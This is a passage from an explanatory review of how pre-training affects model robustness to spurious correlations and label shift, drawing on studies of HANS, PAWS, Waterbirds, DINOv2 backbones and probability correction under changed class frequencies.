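In natural language inference, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Tu and colleagues trained models on MNLI, which has 393,000 sentence pairs. In these pairs, a sentence that repeats the other's words usually follows from it. They tested the models on HANS, whose pairs break this pattern. For example, "The judge left" does not follow from "The lawyer who thanked the judge left", although the longer sentence contains all its words.

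The other task is to recognise paraphrases. The training set, QQP, has 364,000 pairs of questions, in which pairs made up of the same words usually mean the same thing. The test set, PAWS, has 677 pairs, many of which differ in meaning because words have been swapped, as in "Are cats faster than dogs?" and "Are dogs faster than cats?"

Tu and colleagues compared BERT, a language model pre-trained on 16 GB of text, with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pre-trained on ten times as much text. They also trained a BERT network from scratch and took results from earlier work for ESIM, another model without pre-training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

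| Model | MNLI (reference) | HANS (shifted) | QQP (reference) | PAWS (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, from scratch | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT-base, pre-trained | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large, pre-trained | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, pre-trained | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, pre-trained | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

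Pre-training helped greatly on HANS but barely on PAWS. Higher accuracy on MNLI, the reference dataset, probably does not fully explain the gain on HANS, since ESIM is ten points more accurate on MNLI than BERT without pre-training but no better on HANS. However, these results do not give a reliable estimate of effective robustness, because two baseline models that both perform at chance on HANS are too few to fit a line.

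The pre-trained models still showed considerable bias. In half of the HANS pairs, the second sentence follows from the first. If a model with an overall accuracy of 62.5% got all of those right, it got only a quarter of the other pairs right. Under the same assumption, RoBERTa-large got 54% of the other pairs right.

About 0.2% of MNLI, or 727 examples, are counterexamples like those in HANS, in which every word of the second sentence occurs in the first but the second does not follow from it. To test whether the models learned from such examples, Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the pairs without entailment, starting with those that shared the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell with each step. When they had removed 6.4% of the training data, roughly 25,000 pairs, most of the pre-trained models performed close to chance, like the models without pre-training. Removing the same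 number of random examples did not cause a comparable drop. RoBERTa-large was slightly more robust than the others as counterexamples became scarcer.

The last removals included many more pairs than the 727 with complete overlap, so pairs with high but incomplete overlap may also have helped. The type of counterexample also seems to matter. About 85% of the 727 belong to the most general of the three HANS categories, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order. BERT-base reached 75.8% on that category but only 59.1% and 52.7% on the other two.

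### Why a few hundred examples can be enough or too few

QQP has 247 counterexamples like those in PAWS, but pre-trained models gained little from them. Tu and colleagues suspected that PAWS examples are harder to learn from, so they trained models directly on up to 11,990 examples from each test collection. Accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to only about 90%. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, compared with 20.7 for PAWS. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on how complicated the pattern is.

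Training on several related datasets at once helped BERT-base learn more from the counterexamples in QQP, and raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. When Tu and colleagues then removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, about 0.06% of the dataset, accuracy on PAWS fell to 38.2%. When they removed 228 random examples instead, it was 44.3%. Reference accuracy was 91.3% in all three cases, so a developer who checked only that number would not have noticed the loss.

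Longer training also helped. Accuracy on the reference data levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until around the tenth. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for up to 20 epochs and obtained 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. The training loss on counterexamples took more than 15 epochs to come close to zero, so if training ends when reference accuracy levels off, the model may not yet have learned from them.

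### How far the two accounts agree

Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training improves robustness to spurious correlations but does not let models extrapolate to unseen patterns. Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that pre-training helps with extrapolation but not with dataset biases. They disagree partly because they use "extrapolation" differently. Tu and colleagues use the word only for patterns absent from the training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count learning from a few counterexamples as extrapolation, and compare the HANS results with their own result for the tint at 90%.

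Both sets of results are consistent with pre-training helping most when counterexamples are scarce but not absent. When every class has hundreds of randomly tinted images, pre-training gives little effective robustness, perhaps because a network trained from scratch can learn from them too. When a very large dataset contains a few hundred simple counterexamples, only the pre-trained models learn enough from them to improve. When there are no counterexamples, the pre-trained models fail as well. No single experiment has tested this whole range, and the number of counterexamples that counts as scarce must differ between tasks.

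The size of the benefit remains in dispute. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hypothesise that pre-training helps only to a limited extent in such cases and does not fix the underlying bias. The remaining errors on HANS support their claim that the bias persists. But RoBERTa-large scored 27 points higher there than the model trained from scratch, which is a large improvement in practice.

Results also differed between patterns that were wholly absent from the fine-tuning data. Pre-trained models did well on unseen tints but failed on HANS when Tu and colleagues had removed the counterexamples from MNLI. This is probably because ordinary ImageNet images do not link a tint to any class, so the model learns no wrong rule about tints during fine-tuning. MNLI without its counterexamples still contains many pairs in which shared words accompany entailment, so the model learns a rule that gives wrong answers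 on HANS.

Longer fine-tuning also had opposite effects on the two models. CLIP's zero-shot classifier began without the bias, so training it longer made it less robust to the tint. BERT started with a new last layer and could not yet do the task. It learned the majority pattern before the counterexamples, so training it longer made it more robust.

### When the correlation is perfect

When every training example follows the spurious correlation, the starting weights can determine which feature a model uses, as in the earlier example with no outdoor cats or indoor dogs. We might therefore expect a good pre-trained model to help most in this case.

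In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested this on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 95% or 100% of the training images. The test images were the same in both cases, with all four combinations of bird and background equally common. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model.

| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
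|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier | 51.3 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Linear probe | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 72.6 | 23.8 | 70.3 | 19.4 |
| Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning | 67.0 | 22.0 | 67.3 | 21.7 |
| Extra training on birds with random backgrounds | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| Background-invariant pre-training, then linear probe | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

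Removing the counterexamples, which made up 5% of the training data, lowered the worst-group accuracy of the three standard adaptation methods by 37 to 51 points. Models trained on the 95% version did better than the zero-shot classifier, but those trained on the 100% version had less than half its worst-group accuracy. The pattern was similar when models had to tell women from men in photographs and the training images showed women in kitchens and men on construction sites. With a perfect correlation, a linear probe on CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 5.3%, compared with 48.3% for the zero-shot classifier.

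How these models represent images may explain the sudden fall. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto backgrounds and found that the vector for the combined image was close to the sum of the vectors of its two parts. The cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. Some of this similarity may arise because image-text models place all natural images in a narrow range of directions. But if the sum is a good approximation, a linear probe can use the bird, the background or both.

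Suppose the two backgrounds are 1.5 times as far apart as the two kinds of bird, in perpendicular directions. If every bird matches its background, the maximum-margin classifier gives the background 1.5² = 2.25 times as much influence as the bird, so it misclassifies every mismatched image. Without variation within the groups, a single counterexample in each class would reduce the background's weight to zero. Real images vary, and the probes did not come close to this ideal with 5% counterexamples, but the example shows why even a few counterexamples can make a large difference.

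The last row of the table shows that pre-training can resolve the ambiguity if it contains the right information. Zaazou and Thomas pasted each bird onto many random backgrounds and averaged the resulting vectors, which largely cancelled out the effects of particular backgrounds. They trained the model to produce this average whatever the background. Extra training on the same kind of images with ordinary class labels helped less, although it also gave the model examples that broke the correlation.

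This method requires a developer to know in advance that the background is the problem. Zaazou and Thomas say it would not work on CelebA, where the spurious feature is part of the person. The birds and scenes came from the same collections as those in Waterbirds, which probably favours the method, but it also raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on real photographs of birds. The comparison includes no model trained from scratch, so it does not measure the effective robustness of ordinary pre-training under a perfect correlation.

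### Stronger versions of the same shift

Making an input less familiar does not always make pre-training more useful. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) varied the size of the shift instead of the strength of the bias. They added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps and trained small networks from scratch on the clean digits and those with the least noise. Among networks trained in the ordinary way, those that did best at step 4 averaged 77.8% accuracy there, 47.7% at step 5 and 26.5% at step 6. Over the same steps, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a much larger network, fell from 97.4% to 84.0% and then 54.8%.

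Li and colleagues attribute these drops to a spurious correlation between small local details and the digit. These details predict the digit well until the noise destroys them, so a model can seem robust to the shift just before it fails.

They then trained linear probes on pre-trained features and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same digits. The two did equally well on clean digits. After one step of noise, CLIP's ResNet-50 fell more than 40 percentage points behind the network trained from scratch. Pre-trained models did slightly worse when digits were rotated by small or moderate amounts, but much better under large rotations. Li and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise is very rare in pre-training images, whereas rotation is more common.

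Adding the mildest noise to the adaptation data sometimes made the pre-trained models much more robust to stronger noise as well. So a modest number of relevant examples in the task's data can make pre-trained features more useful, much as counterexamples did for BERT. Full fine-tuning might have reduced the initial gap because, unlike a linear probe, it can change features that are sensitive to noise.

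### Biased data in the post-training of language models

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared weak and strong biases in much larger models. They used three methods to further train Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions, on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. DPO and KTO also use bad answers and train the model to prefer the good ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three model sizes, first with 10% spurious examples and then with 90%.

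| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document: the preferred response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Questions about a document: the answer is late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions about a document: good answers include a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Arithmetic: good answers include certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
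| Arithmetic: every correct answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |

A stronger bias greatly reduced accuracy in some tasks and did not reduce it in others. Small changes in accuracy are weak evidence of robustness here, because some of the patterns a model can learn do not make its answers wrong. For example, a model that has learned to include a date in every answer can still answer correctly. The largest fall in accuracy came from the pattern of replying "no answer", which is always an error when the question has an answer.

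DPO and KTO lost less accuracy than SFT on the questions about documents, but they also ran for one epoch instead of three, at learning rates four to seven times lower. This lighter training may explain part of the difference, since light fine-tuning also preserved CLIP's robustness to the spurious tint. Larger models were not consistently more robust. After SFT on data with 90% "no answer" responses, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 7.0%, lower than both smaller models.

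## Why do some pre-trained models do well on tests of spurious correlation?

Some pre-trained models make very few errors on Waterbirds, a dataset designed to expose reliance on the background. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas et al., 2025) reports results for a model fine-tuned from DINOv2, a family of models that Meta pre-trained on 142 million unlabelled images. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training images. The fine-tuned model's worst-group accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 63.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 90.6% for the best of three debiasing methods. A network that received only the bird reached 97.2%, so the background seems to have reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy only slightly.

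The gain of more than 30 points on Waterbirds is the strongest evidence against Cohen-Wang and colleagues' claim that pre-training does little about dataset bias. Waterbirds contains counterexamples to the spurious correlation, so its shift is in-support, and the gain is too large to dismiss. Whether the claim holds depends on where the gain comes from.

### Worst-group accuracy across backbones

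A classifier's backbone is the pre-trained network that supplies its features. In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) trained linear probes on the frozen features of several backbones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four sizes of DINOv2 and for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about 2 billion web images with text. In the cats-and-dogs task, every cat in the training images was indoors and every dog outdoors, and the test images reversed this.

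| Backbone | Parameters | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Cats and dogs, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 21 million | 88.7 | 72.7 | 56.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 86 million | 94.4 | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 300 million | 96.9 | 89.3 | 79.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G | 1.1 billion | 97.8 | 92.8 | 76.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 87.5 | 69.2 | – |

Both model size and the kind of pre-training matter. OpenCLIP is about as large as DINOv2 ViT-L but scores 20 points lower on the worst group. The linear probes that Zaazou and Thomas trained on two other image-text models did similarly badly.

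The cats-and-dogs results are striking because a classifier that relied on the setting would get every test image wrong. They are consistent with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' account, which predicts that pre-training can help when a shift is out-of-support. This shift is out-of-support because the training data contain no outdoor cats or indoor dogs.

Backbones that do well on Waterbirds can still fail on other spurious features. On CelebA, Rammohan and colleagues' linear probe on the smallest DINOv2 model correctly classified 94.2% of all faces but only 31.1% of blond men. Aniraj and colleagues tested whether RAD-DINO, a backbone pre-trained on medical images, could detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays when chest tubes were a spurious cue. Its ROC-AUC was 92.6% on average but 54.3% in the worst group, where guessing gives 50%.

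Even with birds, the result depends on the task. Aniraj and colleagues also trained DINOv2 ViT-B to recognise 200 species from CUB, the collection that supplied the birds for Waterbirds, and tested it on the same birds with misleading backgrounds. With a frozen backbone, accuracy was 89.2% on the original photographs and 76.6% on the misleading backgrounds. Full fine-tuning raised the first figure to 91.6% but lowered the second to 68.4%. A network that saw the birds without any background scored 88.8%. So the backbone that almost ignored the background when sorting birds into two classes relied on it heavily when sorting them into 200.

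Newer backbones can also do better on language tasks. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy for DeBERTa-v3 than for BERT on MNLI. It attributes this to general improvements in language models since BERT, which is a claim more about overall quality than about robustness.

### Higher accuracy without effective robustness

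A better classifier usually does better on every group, including the worst one. Suppose that models trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs all follow the line

probit of worst-group accuracy = probit of reference accuracy − 1.

As in the earlier example, the setting matches the animal in 90% of reference photographs. Suppose also that each model is equally accurate on outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The table compares three models, with accuracies in per cent.

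| Model | Matched animals | Mismatched animals (worst group) | Reference accuracy | Predicted worst-group accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 87.9 | 50.0 | 84.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Pre-trained model A | 99.2 | 84.1 | 97.7 | 84.1 | 0 |
| Pre-trained model B | 98.6 | 90.0 | 97.7 | 84.1 | 5.9 points |

Model A gains 34 points on the worst group, so it is a better choice than the model trained from scratch. But it has no effective robustness, because we would expect a network trained from scratch to do just as well on mismatched animals if it reached a reference accuracy of 97.7%. Only model B shows a benefit specific to the bias.

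Simple arithmetic explains part of the link between the two accuracies. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a proportion p of reference examples, even a model that gets all of those right must satisfy

accuracy on counterexamples ≥ (reference accuracy − p) / (1 − p).

With p = 95%, as in Waterbirds, a model with 97% reference accuracy must classify at least 40% of the counterexamples correctly, and a model with 99% must classify at least 80% correctly. A model cannot get close to perfect reference accuracy by predicting from the background alone, whether or not it was pre-trained.

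The DINOv2 results fit this explanation surprisingly well. For the smallest model, the probit of worst-group accuracy is 0.61 below the probit of average accuracy. Subtracting 0.61 from the probit of average accuracy for each of the three larger models predicts worst-group accuracies of 83.7%, 89.6% and 92.0%, and the actual ones are 84.0%, 89.3% and 92.8%. The same rule predicts 70.6% for OpenCLIP, which scored 69.2%. All five backbones therefore lie close to one line, and using a larger backbone mostly moves a model along that line.

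This does not measure effective robustness, because the line comes from pre-trained models, and models trained from scratch might follow a lower line. The average accuracy is also not the reference accuracy, because it is computed on the test set, where half the birds of each class have the wrong background.

The ResNet-50 result that Rammohan and colleagues quote from earlier work cannot fill the gap. The model's reported accuracy is 97.3% on average and 72.6% on the worst group. The smallest groups each make up about 11% of the test images, so a model with that worst-group accuracy could average at most 97.0% over the test set. The 97.3% must therefore be an average with different group weights, presumably the groups' shares of the training data. A reader who compared it directly with the 88.7% for DINOv2 ViT-S would wrongly conclude that the ResNet-50 was much more accurate and much less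 robust.

ImageNet-9, a test that sorts ImageNet objects into nine broad categories and replaces their backgrounds, allows a better comparison. Aniraj and colleagues include four models trained only on ImageNet. Since the task also comes from ImageNet, these can serve as models trained from scratch.

| Model | Original images | Objects on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 96.4 | 84.6 |
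| ResNet-152, ImageNet only | 97.3 | 87.4 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 97.9 | 87.9 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet only | 98.0 | 89.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 98.1 | 87.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 98.3 | 90.2 |

A probit line fitted to the first four models predicts an accuracy on random backgrounds of about 89.3% for DINOv2 ViT-B and 89.9% for ViT-L, so their effective robustness is roughly −2 and 0 points, respectively. Four models are a weak baseline, and rounding alone could shift these estimates by a few tenths of a point, but these results don't suggest that DINOv2 protects against misleading backgrounds. Aniraj and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the drop in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds, which was 6.0 points for DINOv2 ViT-B and 4.7 for the ResNet-152.

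### Core features that are easier to extract

General accuracy does not explain why some pre-trained models do better on these tests. One possible reason is that their features make an animal easier to recognise than the background. Lim and colleagues tested this with photographs of cats and dogs in which colour was the spurious feature. In the training set, 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark, while the test set balanced the colours. They trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and fine-tuned another that had been pre-trained on ImageNet.

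They compared each network's predictions with the true labels and with a "shortcut label" that counts only dark cats as cats. The two labels differ only for bright cats. The predictions of the network trained from scratch matched the shortcut label more, while those of the pre-trained network matched the true labels more. The pre-trained network therefore relied less on colour and more on the animal, after training on the same data.

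Lim and colleagues also used the neural tangent kernel K to measure each label's availability, or how easily each network could learn it. For a vector g of labels,

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. It is high when photographs with the same label tend to change each other's outputs in the same direction.

A simplified kernel shows how pre-training can change which feature is easier to learn. Suppose photographs influence each other with strength a through the animal and b through its colour, and animal and colour agree in 95% of cases, a correlation of 0.9. Up to a common factor, the availability of the animal is a + 0.81b, and that of the colour is 0.81a + b. With a = 1 and b = 4, these are 4.24 and 4.81, so colour is easier to learn. If pre-training makes a = 4 and b = 1, the figures swap and the animal is easier to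 learn. In the actual experiment, the shortcut label was more available both early and late in training in the network trained from scratch, while the true label was more available throughout in the pre-trained network.

This experiment is the most direct challenge to the theory behind Cohen-Wang and colleagues' claim. They prove that, for logistic regression on fixed features, the starting weights do not affect predictions on familiar inputs. Here the training data included both bright cats and dark dogs, yet the starting weights changed which feature the network used. The theorem does not cover networks, because they learn their features, but the result shows that its conclusion can fail for them. The experiment does not show effective robustness, because it compares the two networks without matching their accuracy. Perhaps a network trained from scratch on many more photographs would also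 have learned to recognise the animal.

The benefit was also specific to the task. An ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-18 still relied on the background in Waterbirds. Lim and colleagues report that it recognised 92.7% of waterbirds on water but only 47.2% of those on land. On CelebA, it recognised 82.7% of blond women and 40.4% of blond men.

DINOv2 may do better on Waterbirds because it tends to pick out the main object in a picture. Rammohan and colleagues measured how much of each model's attention, the weight it gives to different regions of the image, fell inside a box drawn around the bird. The share was 82% for the smallest DINOv2 model. Self-supervised training seems to help. Of two networks with the same architecture and the same ImageNet training images, the one trained without labels had a share of 69%, and the one trained on the labels had a share of 39%.

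To test whether this attention was useful, they cropped each image to the region where the smallest DINOv2 model's attention was greatest and trained a linear probe on the crops. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.7% to 80.4%. The attention came entirely from pre-training, so the model had already learned something that helps separate the bird from the background.

Better attention cannot explain why larger DINOv2 models do better, because the share of attention inside the box falls to 61% for the largest one. They presumably do better because their features describe each part of the image in more detail. On CelebA, the same kind of cropping lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 23.3%, because the attention went to the face or the lower body, while the label depends on the hair. A preference for main objects therefore protects against spurious backgrounds but not against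 spurious features that are part of the object.

### Pre-training data that resemble the test

Lim and colleagues point out that the cats-and-dogs result may have arisen because ImageNet contains labelled cats and dogs. The pre-trained network would then have, in effect, already learned the task from data in which colour was a less reliable shortcut. If so, the order of availability is better evidence about pre-training on the right classes than about pre-training in general.

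The same concern applies to the usual benchmarks. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) describes Waterbirds, ImageNet-9 and BFFHQ (face images in which age correlates with gender) as relatively close to the pre-training distribution. It uses them deliberately, because the method it studies needs backbones with useful features for the task. The three datasets are therefore favourable cases for testing whether pre-training protects against bias in an unfamiliar field. The near-chance result on chest X-rays is a warning that it may not, although unfamiliarity may not fully explain that result, since RAD-DINO had seen medical images in pre-training and still failed.

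Having the class in the pre-training data is not enough. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, yet the ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 misclassified more than half of the waterbirds on land. The relation between bird and background in the data may matter more. Zaazou and Thomas gave a CLIP model with a different architecture, ConvNeXt, extra training on labelled birds with random backgrounds, and its worst-group accuracy at a 95% correlation was 85.8%, close to their result with the first CLIP model. The extra images again supplied counterexamples.

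Under this explanation, particular pre-training data can help with particular biases, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues' general claim mostly stands but applies less widely. If a developer happens to choose a backbone whose pre-training covered the same classes without the bias, the fine-tuned model may rely less on the spurious feature. To find out how much of DINOv2's success comes from this, someone would have to remove the images of birds from the 142 million it was trained on and retrain it.

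### Centred birds and enlarged images

Waterbirds also has quirks that can raise scores without any understanding of birds. For example, the bird is usually in the middle of the picture, so a fixed crop removes much of the misleading background without having to locate the bird. When Rammohan and colleagues trained a linear probe on only the central part of each image, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.7% with the smallest DINOv2 model and from 92.8% to 94.9% with the largest.

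They then ranked the test images by how far the bird was from the centre. The centre-crop classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 84.5% on the tenth of images with the most central birds and 78.4% on the tenth with the least central. Aniraj and colleagues designed a two-stage model to use only the object in an image. Trained on Waterbirds, it scored 96.6% on the first set and 92.3% on the second.

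The comparison for the most extreme 1% of images shows a larger fall, from 100% to 81.8% for the two-stage model, but it covers only 58 images at each end. The three worst-group accuracies reported for the least central birds, 63.6%, 72.7% and 81.8%, match 7, 8 and 9 correct answers out of 11. If the worst group does have 11 images, each method differs from the next by only one correct answer.

Image size has an even larger effect. Enlarging the input from 224 to 518 pixels on each side raised the worst-group accuracy of the smallest DINOv2 model from 72.7% to 81.6%, even though the enlargement used interpolation, which adds no detail. Image size alone accounts for a good part of the difference between studies. With a frozen DINOv2 ViT-B, Aniraj and colleagues report 88.5% at 518 pixels, while Rammohan and colleagues report 84.0% at 224 pixels and 89.9% at 518.

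These quirks inflate the absolute numbers, but they are unlikely to explain the differences between backbones. Every backbone is given the same centred birds, and at 224 pixels the largest DINOv2 model is still 20 points better than the smallest. The quirks could exaggerate the advantage of pre-trained models over models trained from scratch, because photographs usually have their subject near the middle and pre-training on them may make a network rely more on that region, but the studies above do not test this.

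### A biased last layer over sound features

A linear probe trains its last layer on the biased data, even when the backbone was not trained on them. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi et al., 2022) argues that this strongly biases the usual way of comparing backbones. If the features describe both the bird and the background, the probe may use the background, and the resulting errors will count against the backbone even though the last layer caused them.

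Their solution is to freeze the backbone and train the last layer on data from the shifted distribution, where the spurious correlation is absent, which shows how well a classifier can do with the backbone's features. They compared supervised training with two methods that don't use labels, self-supervised learning and auto-encoders, which learn to reconstruct their input. Under extreme spurious correlations, both of these methods were more robust than supervised training. Another version of the study, *How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?*, reports that self-supervised models were consistently the most robust across its real and synthetic shifts. Unlike learning without labels, supervised training on biased labels encourages a network to discard core features that it doesn't need to predict those labels.

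Rammohan and colleagues' results show how much the last layer matters on Waterbirds. Retraining it on balanced groups, which requires group labels, raised worst-group accuracy from 72.7% to 90.4% for the smallest DINOv2 model and from 92.8% to 96.4% for the largest. The gap between them shrank from 20 points to 6. Most of the original gap therefore came from how much the last layer relied on the background when trained on biased data, rather than from whether the features could identify the bird.

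*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* finds that whitening frozen features raises the worst-group accuracy of linear probes. Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. As long as every feature varies, the transformation is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information, and every linear rule that was possible before is still possible. The improvement must therefore come from which rule training selects. This fits the earlier finding that networks over-rely on features with a large scale, since whitening removes differences in scale.

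A biased last layer explains the failures of good backbones better than their successes. This explanation supports Cohen-Wang and colleagues on an important point, because a bias that enters through the last layer will affect any backbone whose features include the spurious cue. It also suggests that pre-training can help in ways their measure does not capture. Features that separate bird from background make the bias easier to correct afterwards, even if the classifier trained on biased data has no effective robustness.

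### What would decide the question

The Waterbirds results contradict the claim that pre-trained models remain as vulnerable as others in absolute terms. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make the narrower claim that pre-training gives little effective robustness to dataset bias, but none of the Waterbirds results measures effective robustness. The ImageNet-9 comparison comes closer to measuring it and supports their claim. The failures on CelebA and chest X-rays are also compatible with their claim. Only the cats-and-dogs colour experiment suggests a benefit specific to the bias. It would contradict the narrower claim if the pre-trained network still relied less on colour than a network trained from scratch with the same reference accuracy.

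Waterbirds may be too small to answer this question. It has about 4,800 training images, so a large network trained from scratch would be far less accurate than DINOv2, and comparing them would require extrapolating the baseline a long way. It also has only about 240 counterexamples, of which 56 are waterbirds on land. Pre-training seems to help most when counterexamples are scarce, so even clear effective robustness on Waterbirds could be due to this scarcity and would be weak evidence of robustness to biases with many counterexamples.

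A decisive experiment would use the same kind of task with many more images. Researchers would train one architecture from scratch on training sets of different sizes, to get baseline models with a wide range of accuracies, and fine-tune pre-trained copies of it on the same data. They would keep the image size fixed, place the birds at random, and measure reference accuracy on images with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set. Pre-training one copy on data with birds and another on data without them would separate the benefit of better general features from the benefit of having already seen birds. If the copy pre-trained without birds were well above the baseline even with hundreds of counterexamples in every group, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' claim would be wrong for this kind of bias.

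## What happens to pre-trained models when class frequencies change?

A change in class frequencies can expose two separate weaknesses in a classifier. Its predictions may reflect how common each class used to be, and it may have learned the rare classes badly from few examples. In the log-odds formula given earlier, outdated frequencies affect only the log ratio of the class frequencies, while poor learning affects the evidence from the input. A developer can correct the log ratio after training with simple arithmetic, but this doesn't make up for what the model failed to learn about a rare class.

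Pre-training should help more with scarce examples than with outdated class frequencies. A model that learned to recognise foxes from a large general dataset may need only a few fox photographs from the task's data. But fine-tuning fits the model to the class frequencies in that data, whatever weights it starts from, as in the earlier logistic regression example.

### Correcting for known frequencies

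Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, gives the example of a diagnostic model trained at a hospital that receives many referrals and then used in primary care, where the disease is much rarer. Under label shift, the likelihood ratio p(x|sick) / p(x|healthy) stays the same, so only the decision threshold has to change. If correct answers cost nothing, the best rule is to classify a patient as sick when

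p(x|sick) / p(x|healthy) > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed case) × (share healthy / share sick).

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 99 where 1 patient in 100 is sick and 4 where 1 in 5 is sick. The scan pattern from the earlier example is twenty times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, so it exceeds only the lower threshold. If a missed case is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the thresholds fall to about 5 and 0.2, and the pattern exceeds both.

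Most classifiers output probabilities instead of likelihood ratios, and often for many classes. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, derive the correction for this case from Bayes' rule. In each distribution, p(x|y) equals p(y|x) · p(x) / p(y). Label shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged, so we can set the two expressions equal and solve for the new p(y|x):

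new p(y|x) ∝ old p(y|x) × [new p(y) / old p(y)].

The factor p(x) is the same for every class, so it disappears when we rescale the results to add up to 1. (The appendix to the paper justifies this step by saying that p(y|x) stays the same, which is generally false under label shift. The derivation needs p(x|y) to stay the same.)

Suppose a model learned to tell three kinds of animals apart where deer were common, and a park then uses it where badgers are common. The table shows the correction for one photograph.

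| | Deer | Fox | Badger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old frequency | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| New frequency | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| New frequency ÷ old frequency | 0.286 | 1 | 6 |
| Model's probability | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.171 | 0.100 | 1.800 |
| Corrected probability | 8% | 5% | 87% |

The products add up to 2.071, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. The answer changes from deer to badger without any retraining.

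The correction is meant to improve accuracy under the new class frequencies, but it can make the model do worse on some classes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with extreme shifts, it slightly raised accuracy but significantly lowered average recall (a class's recall is the share of its examples that the model classifies correctly). Many classes had become very rare in those test sets, so the correction made the model predict them less often. For milder shifts, it did not significantly change accuracy. A developer who cares equally about every class can set all the new frequencies equal, which amounts to dividing each class's predicted probability by its old frequency.

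A class absent from the training data has an old frequency of zero, so its ratio is undefined. The model has usually learned to give it a probability near zero, and the formula cannot recover the lost information.

### Estimating unknown frequencies from unlabelled data

After deployment, a developer often has many new inputs but no labels. Counting the model's predictions gives a poor estimate of the new class frequencies, because the model's errors distort the count. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. At a clinic where 20% of patients are sick, it flags 0.9 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 34% of all patients.

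The confusion-matrix method works backwards from that 34%. A confusion matrix records how often a model gives each answer for each true class, and developers can measure it on labelled data from the reference distribution. The method is an old one, which Lipton, Wang and Smola popularised in 2018, according to Zhang and colleagues. Under label shift, the rates of 90% and 20% still apply. If q is the unknown share of sick patients, then

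share flagged = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

q = (share flagged − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2).

With 34% flagged, q is 0.14 / 0.7 = 20%, which is correct. With more than two classes, the same calculation requires inverting the confusion matrix.

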